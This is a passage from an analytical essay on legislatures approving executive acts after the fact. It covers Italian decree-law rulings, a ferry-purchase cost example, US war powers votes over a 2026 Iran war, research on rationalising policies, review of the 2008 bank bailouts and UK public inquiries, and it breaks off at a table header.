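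To the government's credit, it used separate texts, which let the committee tell the two apart. But a body of 69 voting members had reversed, by one vote, a decision the full house had taken six weeks earlier. A refusal constrains a government much less if the government can ask again at a time it chooses.

### What Italian judges do not let conversion cure

By the mid-1990s Italian governments were issuing hundreds of decrees a year, many of them copies of decrees that had just lapsed, so a sixty-day measure could last for years. In Judgment 360 of 1996, which concerned rules on waste, the Constitutional Court held that a government may not reissue a lapsed decree with essentially the same content unless it has new and extraordinary reasons. Reissuing largely ended after that. Brazil amended its constitution in 2001 to forbid reissuing a measure in the same annual session, after presidents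 had renewed some measures dozens of times. Article 86 of the Spanish constitution contains no such ban, though the Italian court probably would not have accepted a lost vote and a weekend of protests as new and extraordinary reasons.

Under the 1996 judgment, parliament could cure the defect of reissuing a decree by converting it. In Judgment 171 of 2007 the court refused to extend this to a decree that had never been urgent. The government had used a decree on local authorities to loosen the rules that barred people with certain convictions from local office, and the court struck the provision down even though parliament had converted it. If conversion cured every defect, an ordinary majority could alter the constitution's division of power between parliament and government. John Breckinridge had objected to ratifying Lincoln's acts on much the same ground. The 2007 ruling also fits the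 rule from agency law, because parliament could not have authorised a decree without urgency in advance.

The clearest recent example is an Italian decree of May 2023 that dismissed any head of an opera foundation who had already turned seventy, with effect from 1 June. This applied only to the superintendent of the San Carlo theatre in Naples. The decree also reorganised pension agencies and extended various deadlines. Both houses converted it, each after a confidence vote. In Judgment 146 of 2024, the Corte costituzionale (2024) found no urgent reason for the dismissal and no connection between it and the rest of the decree. The court reasoned that parliament can examine a decree properly in sixty days only if its subject is narrow, and that otherwise the decree becomes "a bill with guaranteed urgency" into which ministers can put anything.

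Review by the Constitutional Court is a valuable backstop, but it is slow and catches only obvious cases. The ruling came more than a year after the dismissal. In its *Report on the Activities of the Constitutional Court for the Year 2025*, the court describes its review as limited to cases of a "clear break" between the emergency and the provision in question.

The citizenship decree of 28 March 2025 shows what a government can gain by acting quickly when parliament later converts the decree. Until then, anyone descended from an Italian citizen could claim citizenship, however distant the ancestor. The decree restricted this right for people born abroad with another nationality, and exempted only those who had applied by the night before. If the government had proposed an ordinary bill, many thousands of people would have hurried to apply while parliament debated it. Parliament amended the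 decree and converted it in May without a confidence vote. In Judgment 63 of 2026 the Corte costituzionale upheld the new limits, finding that parliament could reasonably require a genuine connection with Italy, even from people born before the reform.

Parliament also remained free to reject the decree. Because the decree withheld a benefit, rejecting it would have let applicants resume their claims with a two-month delay. The Spanish rent decree instead granted a benefit, which became harder to withdraw with each letter a tenant sent.

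### When conversion is a real check

A conversion vote tests a decree when the decree lapses by default, the government lacks a secure majority, legislators can vote on each measure separately, and the vote comes before many people have acted on it. Spain met most of these conditions in April 2026, and Congress rejected the decree. In Italy, decrees also lapse by default and the deadline is fairly short, but a secure majority and confidence votes cancel much of the effect.

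It is difficult to have all four at once. According to Doménech Pascual, the fragmentation that lets the Spanish Congress reject decrees is also why governments there issue so many, since they cannot get bills through. A shorter deadline leaves less time to read the text, and even a very short one may not stop people from acting on a decree before it is rejected. Congress rejected the September decrees within days, but some tenants had already claimed their rights in the first 24 hours, according to El Español's *El limbo legal que deja el 'no' a los decretos 'Maricarmen'* (2026).

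A better remedy would be to limit what a decree can do before the vote. The rent decree could have kept expiring leases in force at the old rent until Congress decided, and offered the two-year extension only after approval. Tenants would have been just as well protected in April, and if Congress had refused, landlords would have had to accept the old rent for only a few weeks.

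## Why legislatures and publics approve what they would have refused

The Spanish Congress rejected several decrees within days or weeks, while it could still undo most of their effects. A legislature that votes later, when less can be undone, may approve a decision it would have refused beforehand, even if none of its members has changed their mind.

Suppose a government wants to buy some ferries, and the legislature thinks they are worth £4 million less than they cost. If the government asks first, approving would lose £4 million and refusing would lose nothing, so the legislature refuses. If the government instead signs a contract without asking, with a £6 million penalty for cancelling, keeping the ferries would lose £4 million and cancelling would lose £6 million. The legislature then approves the purchase, though it still thinks the ferries are a bad buy.

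The approval shows only that reversing the purchase would have cost more than accepting it. A government that understands this will sign first and ask later. It may even welcome a heavy penalty clause, because the legislature would have cancelled if the penalty had been only £2 million. With a penalty of £60 million, the legislature would keep ferries that lose £59 million. The more reversal costs, the larger the mistake the legislature will accept, with no upper limit. If reversal is impossible, a no vote cannot stop the purchase, and a yes vote doesn't show whether the purchase was sensible.

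The legislature could approve the ferries and still dismiss the minister who bought them, if its majority were willing. It could also refuse approval to deter similar purchases. If approval would encourage the government to make an equally bad purchase next year, approving costs £8 million in all, while cancelling now costs £6 million, provided that it deters the second purchase. If the first purchase is irreversible, the legislature can deter another only through punishment, such as dismissing the minister.

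Legislators reason this way about wars. In January 2026 Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, voted to require congressional approval for further military action in Venezuela. In March, after President Donald Trump had attacked Iran without asking Congress, Young voted against a similar limit. *Congress Declines to Demand a Say in the Iran War* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) quotes his warning that the danger "will only grow if we limit the President's military options". Young may well have been right about the danger, but his argument would apply whether or not the attack was wise.

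### How presidents gain by acting first

A president can gain by acting first even when reversing the action would cause no loss or disruption. Congress can withhold permission by doing nothing, but it needs two-thirds of each house to undo a decision over a veto. *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power* (Moe and Howell, 1999) illustrates this by arranging policies along a line.

In a hypothetical example, the steel tariff is 2 per cent. The middle member of Congress wants 4 per cent and the president wants 9. A third of the members, just enough to sustain a veto, want at least 6. If only Congress can change the tariff, it chooses 4 per cent, and the president signs because he prefers that to 2. If the president can change it alone, he sets it at 6. Most members would like to lower it, but the third who want at least 6 will sustain his veto. If he set it at 9, more than two-thirds of Congress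 would prefer a lower figure and could override him.

Moe and Howell thought that even this understated the president's advantage. Members of Congress want to be re-elected, and few voters reward them for defending Congress's power. Each member would benefit if the others did that work, so little of it gets done. A bill must also get through committees and floor votes in both houses, while a president who likes things as they are needs to block it at only one of those stages. The president can also veto a bill that passes, and Congress had overridden only about 7 per cent of vetoes.

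Their article proposes a theory but does not test it, though they were collecting data at the time. In *Intra Party Competition and Presidential Unilateral Action*, Foster (2019) makes the fair objection that Congress does sometimes act, and that saying it must have had less of a collective-action problem on those occasions explains little.

### The sixty-day clock

Congress tried to protect itself from faits accomplis with the War Powers Resolution, which it passed over President Richard Nixon's veto in 1973. A president who sends forces into hostilities without permission must notify Congress within 48 hours. He must then end the operation after sixty days, or ninety if he needs longer to withdraw safely, unless Congress authorises it. On paper this is like the Italian rule for decrees. But courts usually avoid cases about war, and presidents have disputed whether the law is constitutional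 and what "hostilities" means.

President Barack Obama began bombing Libya in March 2011. When the sixty-day limit on unauthorised hostilities ran out in May, his administration argued that the American role, by then mostly support for NATO allies, was too limited to count as hostilities. On 24 June the House of Representatives refused to authorise the operation, by 295 to 123. The same day it refused, by 238 to 180, to cut off most of the money. Some members opposed the cut because it exempted refuelling and surveillance flights, and they feared that voting for it would amount to approving those flights. Congress neither authorised nor stopped the operation, which continued until October.

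Government lawyers can later present a legislature's silence as consent. The Justice Department's opinion on Libya relied heavily on earlier military actions in which, it said, Congress had acquiesced. Bradley and Morrison (2012), in *Historical Gloss and the Separation of Powers*, object that this assumes Congress will defend its powers whenever it disagrees with a president. Vetoes discourage it from trying, and many members are more loyal to their party than to Congress. Bradley and Morrison would give more weight to silence when a practice is old and presidents of both parties have followed it. Private law is much stricter, and would not treat a client's failure to sue as approval of everything his agent does next.

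### Congress and the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Trump notified Congress on 2 March, according to ABC News (2026), so the War Powers Resolution's sixty-day limit ran out on 1 May. His administration argued that a ceasefire on 7 April had ended the hostilities, although the US navy was still blockading Iran. In a discussion summarised in Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026), two former government lawyers rejected this argument. One of them, Brian Finucane, cited the Prize Cases, in which the Supreme Court treated Lincoln's blockade as an act of war.

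Members of Congress who opposed the war forced one vote after another on ending it. The main ones were:

| Date in 2026 | Chamber | For ending or limiting the war | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Senate | 47 | 53 |
| 5 March | House | 212 | 219 |
| 19 May | Senate (to advance a resolution) | 50 | 47 |
| 3 June | House | 215 | 208 |
| 23 June | Senate | 50 | 48 |
| 23 July | House | 214 | 208 |
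| 23 July | Senate | 47 | 49 |
| 24 September | Senate (to advance a resolution) | 49 | 50 |
| 19 November | Senate | 48 | 51 |

In June, the House and Senate passed the same text, U.S. Congress' *H. Con. Res. 86* (2026), which directed Trump to withdraw from hostilities except to defend against imminent attack. Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, reported that this was the first time both chambers had given a president such an order under the 1973 law. The resolution had no practical effect. It did not go to Trump for signature, and most lawyers think the Supreme Court's 1983 immigration ruling leaves such orders without legal force. The White House said the vote had "no significance" and the resolution had passed only because two Republicans were away, according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026).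 The White House was right about the absences, since two more votes against would have produced a tie.

In July, Trump declared the ceasefire over, and the strikes continued, according to Associated Press' *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026). The House passed a further resolution in September, and the Senate rejected it in November, after the Republicans lost the midterm elections. Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026) quotes Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, as saying that the war had been unconstitutional from the start and that Trump had ignored the June resolution.

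Legislators showed little sign here of resigning themselves to the war. Senate support for ending it stayed between 47 and 50 votes for nearly nine months, and most members voted with their party throughout. Most of the few who changed their votes turned against the president. Susan Collins of Maine changed hers at about the sixty-day deadline, according to NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, so the deadline may have had some influence even though nobody could enforce it. Congress's main problem was that its refusal had no effect. If the law had really required Trump to win a vote in each house by 1 May, he might well have lost, since less than three weeks later the Senate voted to advance a resolution against the war.

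The day after the June vote, the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion, mostly to replenish the Pentagon after the war (ABC News, *White House asks Congress for $87.6B for Iran war*, 2026). This is close to the ferry problem. The military had already fired the missiles, so a member who thought the war was a mistake could still want to replace them. Similarly, in 1861 Congress voted to pay Lincoln's soldiers before it declared that he had raised them lawfully.

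The June resolution may still matter later. Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, argued that a vote by both houses is strong evidence against any future claim that Congress acquiesced. The vote might also make judges more willing to hear a case, because some have said they would intervene only if the president and Congress had reached an impasse. These effects would help restrain the next war more than this one.

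### Rallies

Public approval can also rise because a crisis leads people to support whoever is in charge. The political scientist John Mueller called this "rallying round the flag" in 1970, and thought it followed sudden, dramatic international events that involved the president directly. In Gallup's polls, approval of George W. Bush rose from 51 per cent just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 to 90 per cent about two weeks later. John F. Kennedy's approval reached 83 per cent after the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, so a rally is poor evidence that people think a decision was good.

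Patriotism is one explanation for why the public rallies behind a government after it acts. Another is that opposition politicians hold back their criticism at first, so the public hears only the government's case. If the second explanation is right, an early and critical debate would make the rally smaller.

Large rallies are unusual. Bradley Lian and John Oneal studied about a hundred American uses of force between 1950 and 1984 and found that, on average, they hardly changed the president's approval rating. The Iran war produced no obvious rally among voters, though Republican members of Congress did rally. Early polls showed scepticism, and by June only one American in four thought the war had been worth its costs. Rallies also affect approval given in advance. Three days after the 2001 attacks, Congress authorised force with only one vote against across both houses.

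### Getting used to a decision

The legislature in the ferry example dislikes the ferries as much after the purchase as before. Real people may start to like them more once they can't get rid of them. Psychologists call this rationalisation, and some attribute it to people's wish to believe that their society is fair and sensible.

Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost found in 2002 that people can come to favor an outcome before it happens. Shortly before the 2000 presidential election, they gave people different accounts of how likely George W. Bush or Al Gore was to win. Among people who cared about the result, both Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate's victory as more desirable when they thought it was more likely.

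Kristin Laurin, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, then looked for a further jump in approval at the moment a change takes effect. The first of three field studies in her paper *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) concerned a ban on selling plastic water bottles in San Francisco. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, she surveyed 29 residents the day before the ban took effect and 50 the following week, and the second group liked it better. This is weak evidence because the groups were small and were made up of different people.

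The other two studies followed the same people over time. In one, reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018), Laurin asked smokers in Ontario where they smoked, shortly before the province banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Those she asked again after the ban began recalled having smoked less in those places than they had first reported, while those she asked again just before it began gave much the same answers as before. The comparison makes this a better design, though the study measured memories of smoking and not support for the law.

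In the third study, Laurin surveyed Americans twice before Trump's inauguration in January 2017 and once in the three days after it. Their attitudes to his presidency improved once he took office, even among people who had preferred another candidate or thought he had performed badly at the inauguration. Laurin had published her plan for the study in advance, which makes it harder to select a convenient result afterwards. But the study had no comparison group, because everyone in it lived through the inauguration. Some people whose attitudes improved may also still have been hostile to his presidency.

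Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told people about a plan to lower speed limits in cities. Some read that the change would definitely happen, and others that officials might still vote it down. Compared with a control group, the first group favoured the change more and the second favoured it less. If this holds outside the laboratory, the public will tend to accept a decision before it is reviewed if nobody expects the review to overturn it, but will keep objecting if there is a real chance of refusal.

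Some caution is sensible, because *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* repeated other researchers' related experiment, with the results its title describes. The effect also varies by subject. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, while attitudes moved less after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage. *System justification and democracy*, by Vargas Salfate, Scheffauer and Gil de Zúñiga, found that people treat current political institutions as part of the status quo, but not the principles of liberal democracy. People may therefore get used to a particular decree and still not favour government by decree.

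### Publics and legislatures that object

Some of the best evidence that the public is not resigned to presidents acting alone comes from the American political scientists Andrew Reeves and Jon Rogowski, who argue that voters dislike it even when they agree with the policy. *Congressional Gridlock, Interbranch Conflict* reports that deadlock in Congress may make unilateral action more attractive to the public, but a president may still lose more support by acting alone than he gains by keeping a promise. People more committed to the rule of law objected more.

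Other experiments qualify this. In the six reported in *By All Means* (Seo, Rogowski and Stone, 2016), people supported a president's use of unilateral power considerably more when the public backed the policy. Voters probably do care how a president acts, but a popular president can act despite their disapproval. Trump had no vote of Congress for the Iran war, and the war was not popular. Kaine took the midterm results as a verdict on the war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers*, but he also mentioned the price of food and fuel, which would have angered voters however the war had begun.

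Legislatures can also oppose a decision without reversing it. In May 1997 President Bill Clinton dropped an order favourable to trade unions because Senate Republicans were holding up his nominee for labour secretary. In 2019 both houses voted to end American involvement in the war in Yemen. Trump vetoed the resolution, but according to Anderson the same coalition put limits into later defence bills, which Trump accepted because he needed the money they provided.

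Congress's control over money is strongest when the president needs the bill. In 1973 Nixon vetoed a first attempt to stop the bombing of Cambodia, then accepted a cut-off date of 15 August to keep the government funded. George W. Bush vetoed a similar attempt over Iraq in 2007, and Congress gave way and paid for the extra troops. Ferejohn and Hills, in *Blank Checks, Insufficient Balances*, conclude that Congress has ample powers and lacks only the incentive to use them. That seems right about domestic policy but is too optimistic about a war already under way, when members who withhold money risk blame for abandoning the troops.

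### When a late yes is sincere

A legislature may also approve late because it has learned something. Suppose the ferries are equally likely to turn out to be worth £2 million more than they cost or £10 million less. The legislature expects to lose £4 million on average, so it refuses beforehand, as in the first example. If the government buys them anyway, the legislature can wait until it knows their worth. It then keeps good ferries, gaining £2 million, or cancels bad ones, losing the £6 million penalty. The average loss is now £2 million, so the review helps, but refusing at the start would still have been better.

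If cancelling cost only £1 million, buying the ferries before the review would bring an average gain of £500,000, so the legislature should want the government to act first. Whether it makes sense to decide quickly and review later therefore depends a great deal on how much it costs to reverse the decision.

Stockholm tested its congestion charge before holding a referendum on it. Polls before the test showed most residents against the charge. The city charged drivers from January to the end of July 2006, and traffic into the centre fell by about a fifth. It then stopped charging, and in the referendum that September a narrow majority voted to bring the charge back. Because the charge had already ended, voters can't have approved it on the grounds that it was too late to refuse, though some may have got used to it.

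## After-the-fact review of the 2008 bank bailouts and Federal Reserve lending

A government cannot lend a failing company $85 billion as a trial, the way Stockholm tried charging drivers and stopped before asking voters about the charge. In September 2008 the United States rescued its financial system in two ways at once. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, lent money under a power it already had and explained the loans later. The Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion, and the House of Representatives rejected the plan, then approved it four days later.

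### Lending without a vote

In 2008, Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act let the Fed's governing board authorise loans to almost any person or company in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The borrower had to show that other banks would not lend it enough, and had to offer security that satisfied the regional Fed bank making the loan. Neither the president nor Congress had to approve. The Fed had last lent this way in the Great Depression, according to *Federal Reserve System* (2011), a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

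It did so again in March 2008 for Bear Stearns, an investment bank whose lenders were withdrawing their money. The Fed sent $13 billion through JPMorgan Chase, a larger bank, to keep Bear Stearns open over a weekend. It then lent about $29 billion to a new company that took over a pool of mortgage-related assets, so that JPMorgan would buy the rest of Bear Stearns.

American International Group (AIG), an insurer, had guaranteed debts that depended on mortgages, and it owed its customers more and more cash as house prices fell. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2017) recounts that AIG told the New York Fed on Friday 12 September 2008 that it needed $13 billion to $18 billion. By the end of the weekend it needed more than $75 billion. On Tuesday the Fed offered to lend up to $85 billion in return for interest, fees and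 79.9 per cent of the company. All but one of AIG's directors voted to accept that day because they thought bankruptcy would be worse.

Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, three Republican members of the commission that later investigated the crisis, defended the AIG rescue in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*. They argued that rescuing AIG unnecessarily would waste public money and anger voters, while wrongly letting it fail would bring down the world's financial system. For example, if officials thought there was a one in twenty chance of a collapse that would cost $5 trillion, the expected loss from doing nothing was $250 billion, almost three times the loan to AIG.

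This is a good argument for lending, and also for checking the officials' work afterwards, because almost any rescue passes the test if the officials can choose the probability themselves. The argument has no bearing on whether the terms were lawful or fair.

### How Congress got its reviewers

The Bush administration proposed the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) two days after the AIG loan. The Treasury's first draft was three pages and would have barred courts and agencies from reviewing the Treasury secretary's decisions. Congressional leaders removed that clause and added an oversight panel, a special inspector general and regular audits by GAO. The House rejected the bill anyway on 29 September, by 228 votes to 205, and American share prices fell by nearly 9 per cent that day. The Senate added tax breaks and a higher limit on insured deposits, and the House passed the new version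 on 3 October by 263 to 171.

Congress secured reviewers for the bailout by bargaining before the first vote, while the Treasury still needed its consent. After the House rejected the bill, Congress mostly added provisions to win votes. The Fed did not need consent for its loans, so Congress had no leverage and had to impose reviewers later.

But Congress had given broad permission. The law defined "troubled assets" as mortgages and related securities, plus any other financial instrument the Treasury secretary thought it necessary to buy, as long as he told Congress. Eleven days after the vote, the Treasury set aside $250 billion to buy shares in banks. In December, after the Senate blocked a rescue of the car makers, President George W. Bush lent them TARP money, so members who thought they had approved the purchase of bad mortgages had also approved the rescue of General Motors.

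Congress had also kept a weak check on the second $350 billion. The Treasury could spend the money unless both houses passed a resolution against it within 15 days, and the president could veto that resolution. In January 2009 the Senate rejected such a resolution by 52 to 42, so the House vote a week later against releasing the money had no effect.

### What the reviewers did

Congressional leaders appointed the five members of the Congressional Oversight Panel, which reported every month but could not compel anyone to testify. Its clearest success concerned warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Banks that took TARP money gave the Treasury warrants, and many bought them back when they repaid. In July 2009 the panel reported that the Treasury was getting only about 66 per cent of what the warrants were worth. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel (2011), the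 Treasury changed its method, partly because of this criticism, and later sales brought in 103 per cent.

The panel could do this because the Treasury had more warrants to sell. But in the first weeks, the Treasury had given tens of billions of dollars to very large banks without asking them to report how they used it, and the panel could not undo that. Nobody had collected the information, so the panel concluded that the public would never know what the banks did with the money.

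The special inspector general, a former prosecutor named Neil Barofsky, had much stronger powers, including subpoenas, search warrants and arrests. His investigators helped convict Lee Farkas, the chairman of a mortgage lender, whose associates at Colonial Bank had tried to obtain $553 million from TARP while hiding a huge fraud. A judge sentenced Farkas to 30 years in prison in 2011. Over the following decade the office's cases led to hundreds of convictions, mostly of people at small banks and people who swindled homeowners. Those convicted had cheated the rescue program or the banks in it. The inspector general's job did not include punishing anyone for designing the program badly.

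Barofsky did criticise one important decision. In November 2008 the New York Fed wanted to cancel AIG's guarantees, and asked eight of the banks that held them to accept less than full value. Most refused, and the Fed gave up and let the banks have the full $62 billion. A year later, Barofsky reported that the Fed had barely tried to negotiate. He could examine the decision only because AIG had taken TARP money as well as Fed loans.

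GAO had little authority over the Fed's emergency lending until Congress ordered a one-time audit in 2010. Loans under the emergency programs had peaked at more than $1 trillion, and GAO found that neither the Fed's board nor the New York Fed had tracked how much they could lose across all the programs if the economy got worse. The regional Fed banks had awarded eight of their ten largest contracts without competition. The New York Fed had no specific rule against its staff owning shares in some of the nonbank companies it was rescuing. GAO also found that the board had not fully recorded why it lent to affiliates of a few large securities dealers.

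GAO reported that the closed programs had lost no money, and the Fed agreed to "strongly consider" GAO's seven recommendations. The audit competently examined how the Fed ran its programs, but Congress had not asked GAO whether the Fed should have created them.

### The commission and its dissents

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up in 2009, had ten members and subpoena powers. It reported in January 2011 that the crisis had been avoidable. It also found that the government had been "ill prepared" and had added to the panic by saving Bear Stearns, letting the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail and then saving AIG. Because its task was to explain the causes of the crisis, it said only that people would debate for a long time whether the rescues were right.

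Only the six Democrats endorsed these conclusions, while all four Republicans dissented (KUNC, *Human Action and Inaction Caused 2008 Financial Crisis, Report Concludes*, 2011). Hennessey and his two colleagues thought the majority had listed everything that went wrong without separating essential causes from minor ones. They pointed out that banks had also failed in European countries with stricter rules. They also defended the decision not to rescue Lehman because, in their view, it had neither a buyer nor enough collateral for a lawful Fed loan. The fourth Republican, Peter Wallison, wrote a separate dissent that called the majority's account a "just so story" (Wallison, in *Dissenting Statement*).

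The dissenters' point about Europe is strong. But a verdict that splits exactly by party puts little pressure on officials, who can cite whichever half suits them. The verdict also came too late to shape the main reform, the Dodd-Frank overhaul of financial regulation, which Congress had passed six months earlier.

The commission also had to refer people who might have broken the law to the attorney general. One of its members, Brooksley Born, said it had made several referrals but would not name anyone, Fortune (2016) recalled when the National Archives released the commission's records. *On 8th Anniversary of Lehman Bankruptcy, Senator Warren Calls for IG Review* (2016), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, reported that the records showed referrals of nine people and 14 companies, none of whom had been criminally prosecuted by September 2016. Warren called this an "abysmal failure",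 but conceded in *Warren Letter to DOJ IG* that not everyone accused is guilty, and that some of those referred had been investigated or had reached civil settlements. While the referrals stayed secret, the public could not tell whether prosecutors had been timid or the evidence had been thin.

### Who borrowed

The Fed at first refused to name the companies that had borrowed from it. It argued that depositors and lenders would take borrowing as a sign of distress, and that banks would then avoid asking for help until it was too late. Bloomberg, the news company, requested records of the loans in 2008 and sued when the Fed withheld them. Judge Loretta Preska ruled for Bloomberg in August 2009 because she thought the Fed had only guessed at the harm, and an appeals court agreed the following March.

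The Dodd-Frank Act then required the Fed to publish the names of borrowers in its emergency programs, with amounts, dates and terms, which it did on 1 December 2010. The requirement did not cover older loans from the discount window, the Fed's ordinary facility for lending to banks, and GAO could not audit those loans either. They became public only because of Bloomberg's suit and a similar one by Fox Business. The Supreme Court declined to hear the banks' appeal in March 2011, and the Fed released the records ten days later.

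The Fed's worry was reasonable in October 2008, but much less so by 2010, when nearly all the emergency programs had closed. A fixed delay in disclosure meets both concerns, and Congress chose one for later programs. Even so, the public learned who had borrowed only after it was too late to object to any of the loans.

### The shareholders' lawsuit

Starr International, a large AIG shareholder controlled by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued the government in 2011 for more than $20 billion on behalf of itself and other shareholders. In June 2015, after a 37-day trial, Judge Thomas Wheeler ruled that section 13(3) allowed the Fed to charge interest but not to take shares. Brookings' *Starr v. United States* called the ruling the first decisive court rebuke of one of the government's responses to the crisis.

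Wheeler awarded the shareholders nothing. He reasoned that without the loan, AIG would have gone bankrupt and their shares would have been worthless, so the government had made them better off. This conclusion depends on comparing the rescue with no loan at all. Compared with the same loan without the illegal condition, the shareholders lost most of their company, and the government later sold its shares for a gain of at least $17.6 billion. Wheeler's comparison is defensible because the Fed had no duty to lend. But if courts always use it, officials who rescue someone from ruin can attach any unlawful condition without the government owing damages.

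In 2017 the appeals court cancelled the ruling without deciding whether the Fed had broken the law. It held that any wrong was done to AIG, not directly to its shareholders, so only AIG could sue, and its directors had refused to. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in March 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*, so six years of litigation ended without a binding decision on whether the terms were legal.

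### Did repayment vindicate the rescue?

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, once expected TARP to lose $356 billion. In its final accounts, CBO (2024) put the loss at $31 billion. The last investment was repaid in September 2023.

| TARP spending | Paid out ($ billion) | Result for taxpayers ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in banks | 205 | Gain of 16 |
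| Extra help for Citigroup and Bank of America | 40 | Gain of 8 |
| AIG | 68 | Loss of 15 |
| Car makers | 80 | Loss of 12 |
| Help for homeowners | 31 | Loss of 31 |
| Other investments | 20 | Gain of 3 |
| Total | 444 | Loss of 31 |

The gains on the banks show that fears of a $700 billion giveaway were wrong, and the oversight panel credited the Treasury with managing its investments carefully. Defenders of the rescue often cite these gains as proof that it was right, but the panel warned, with good reason, that the low cost did not "necessarily validate" how the Treasury had run the program.

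The final cost of the bailouts does not show how much risk the government took. Suppose the Treasury pays $100 for bank shares that have a four in five chance of returning $110 and a one in five chance of returning $20. The shares return $92 on average, so the Treasury has in effect given the bank $8, even though it will usually make a profit. At one point the government was guaranteeing or insuring assets with a face value of $4.4 trillion. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) included a charge for the risk of the government's investments in its early estimates, but the final figure reflects only what happened. CBO wrote that the result was near the low end of the costs it had thought possible.

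The accounts cover only TARP, but banks could repay it partly because the Fed and other agencies were also supporting them, as CBO's *Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2018) acknowledged. The accounts also count all spending on help for homeowners as a loss. The Treasury set aside $50 billion for this help and spent $31 billion, so the failure to reach more families made the program look $19 billion cheaper. In 2009 the president promised that the main scheme would prevent three to four million foreclosures, but two years later the panel expected it to help 700,000 to 800,000 homeowners.

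The economist Joseph Stiglitz, a severe critic of TARP, told the panel that nobody could say for sure what would have happened without the rescue, but that strong government action had almost certainly helped to pull the economy back from the brink (Stiglitz (2011), in *Witness Testimony of Joseph E. Stiglitz*). His testimony is a much better argument for the rescue than the repayments are. It leaves open whether the same banks would have survived on harsher terms, and it does not account for the harm of leading large banks to expect help next time.

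### The narrower power

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned loans like those to Bear Stearns and AIG. The Fed may now lend under section 13(3) only through programs with broad eligibility, which its rules define as open to at least five borrowers. It may not lend to insolvent companies, and it needs the Treasury secretary's approval beforehand. It must also send Congress a report within seven days, which it publishes online.

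The Fed used the revised power far more widely during the Covid pandemic, creating 13 lending programs in 2020 for borrowers ranging from large companies to state governments. It announced several of them before Congress gave the Treasury up to $454 billion in late March to cover losses on such programs. That November, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin refused to extend several of the programs into 2021. The Fed said publicly that it would have preferred to keep them all, but it needed approval from Mnuchin, an official outside the Fed, to do so.

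The Fed acted within a weekend again in March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday, after its government bonds lost value and its depositors fled. On Sunday, with the Treasury's approval, the Fed offered every bank loans of up to a year against such bonds at face value. A bank whose $100 million of bonds would have sold for $80 million could borrow $100 million. Lending peaked at nearly $170 billion in January 2024. Because the program was open to thousands of banks, the Fed could not use it to save one chosen company or demand a stake in that company. The law let the Fed keep the borrowers' names from the public until a year after the program ended.

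## Public inquiries after crises

A public inquiry is a temporary body that a government or parliament sets up to investigate a disaster, scandal or crisis and report to the public. One example was the commission that split along party lines over the 2008 financial crisis. Britain has a general statute for such inquiries. In April 2026 the Institute for Government, a London think tank, counted 25 under way or announced there.

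### What an inquiry can and cannot do

Britain's *Inquiries Act 2005* lets a minister hold an inquiry when events have caused public concern. The minister appoints the chair, often a judge, and sets the terms of reference, which define what the inquiry will examine. The minister must consult the chair on these terms but does not need the chair's agreement. The chair can order people to hand over documents and testify under oath, and normally holds the hearings in public.

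These powers apply to the government too. In 2023 Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, demanded Boris Johnson's unedited WhatsApp messages and notebooks from his time as prime minister. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, took her to court because it wanted to withhold whatever it considered irrelevant. The High Court ruled that she should decide what was relevant. The panel that oversaw the American bank bailouts had no power to compel the release of documents.

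An inquiry cannot decide whether anyone is liable in civil or criminal law. The official notes to the *Inquiries Act 2005* explain that inquiries exist to establish facts, restore confidence and recommend improvements, and that their findings have no legal effect. But the Act tells inquiries not to hold back even if readers might infer liability from the facts. For example, an inquiry can report that a hospital manager read three warnings about a faulty ventilator and left it in use, but a court would have to decide whether that was negligence.

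An inquiry cannot start itself or make anyone carry out its recommendations. Williams (2026), a law professor at Warwick, complains in the review *Public inquiries* that the Act lets ministers decide whether to hold an inquiry and reduces Parliament to a bystander. The government agreed to an inquiry into the Omagh bombing of 1998 but refused one into the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974. Campaigners can sometimes pressure ministers into holding one. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers on the evidence of faulty accounting software, and the government set up an inquiry after some managers won a group lawsuit.

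Under the *Inquiries Act 2005*, a minister can also end an inquiry early after consulting the chair, dismiss its members, restrict public access and keep material out of the published report. A witness told a committee of the UK Parliament that no minister had used these powers to interfere, although they remained a concern. A Canadian case shows that the concern is reasonable. In January 1997 the Canadian government ordered a commission on the conduct of its soldiers in Somalia to finish by the summer. The commissioners had not yet fully examined how senior officers and officials responded after soldiers tortured a Somali teenager to death.

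Some inquiries operate outside the Act. The Institute for Government explains that these inquiries cannot compel evidence, but they are less adversarial and freer to choose their own methods. The Post Office inquiry began this way, and the government later gave it statutory powers.

### Reporting in time

| Inquiry | Set up | First report | Final report | Was the leader responsible still in office at the first report? |
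|---|---|---|---|---|
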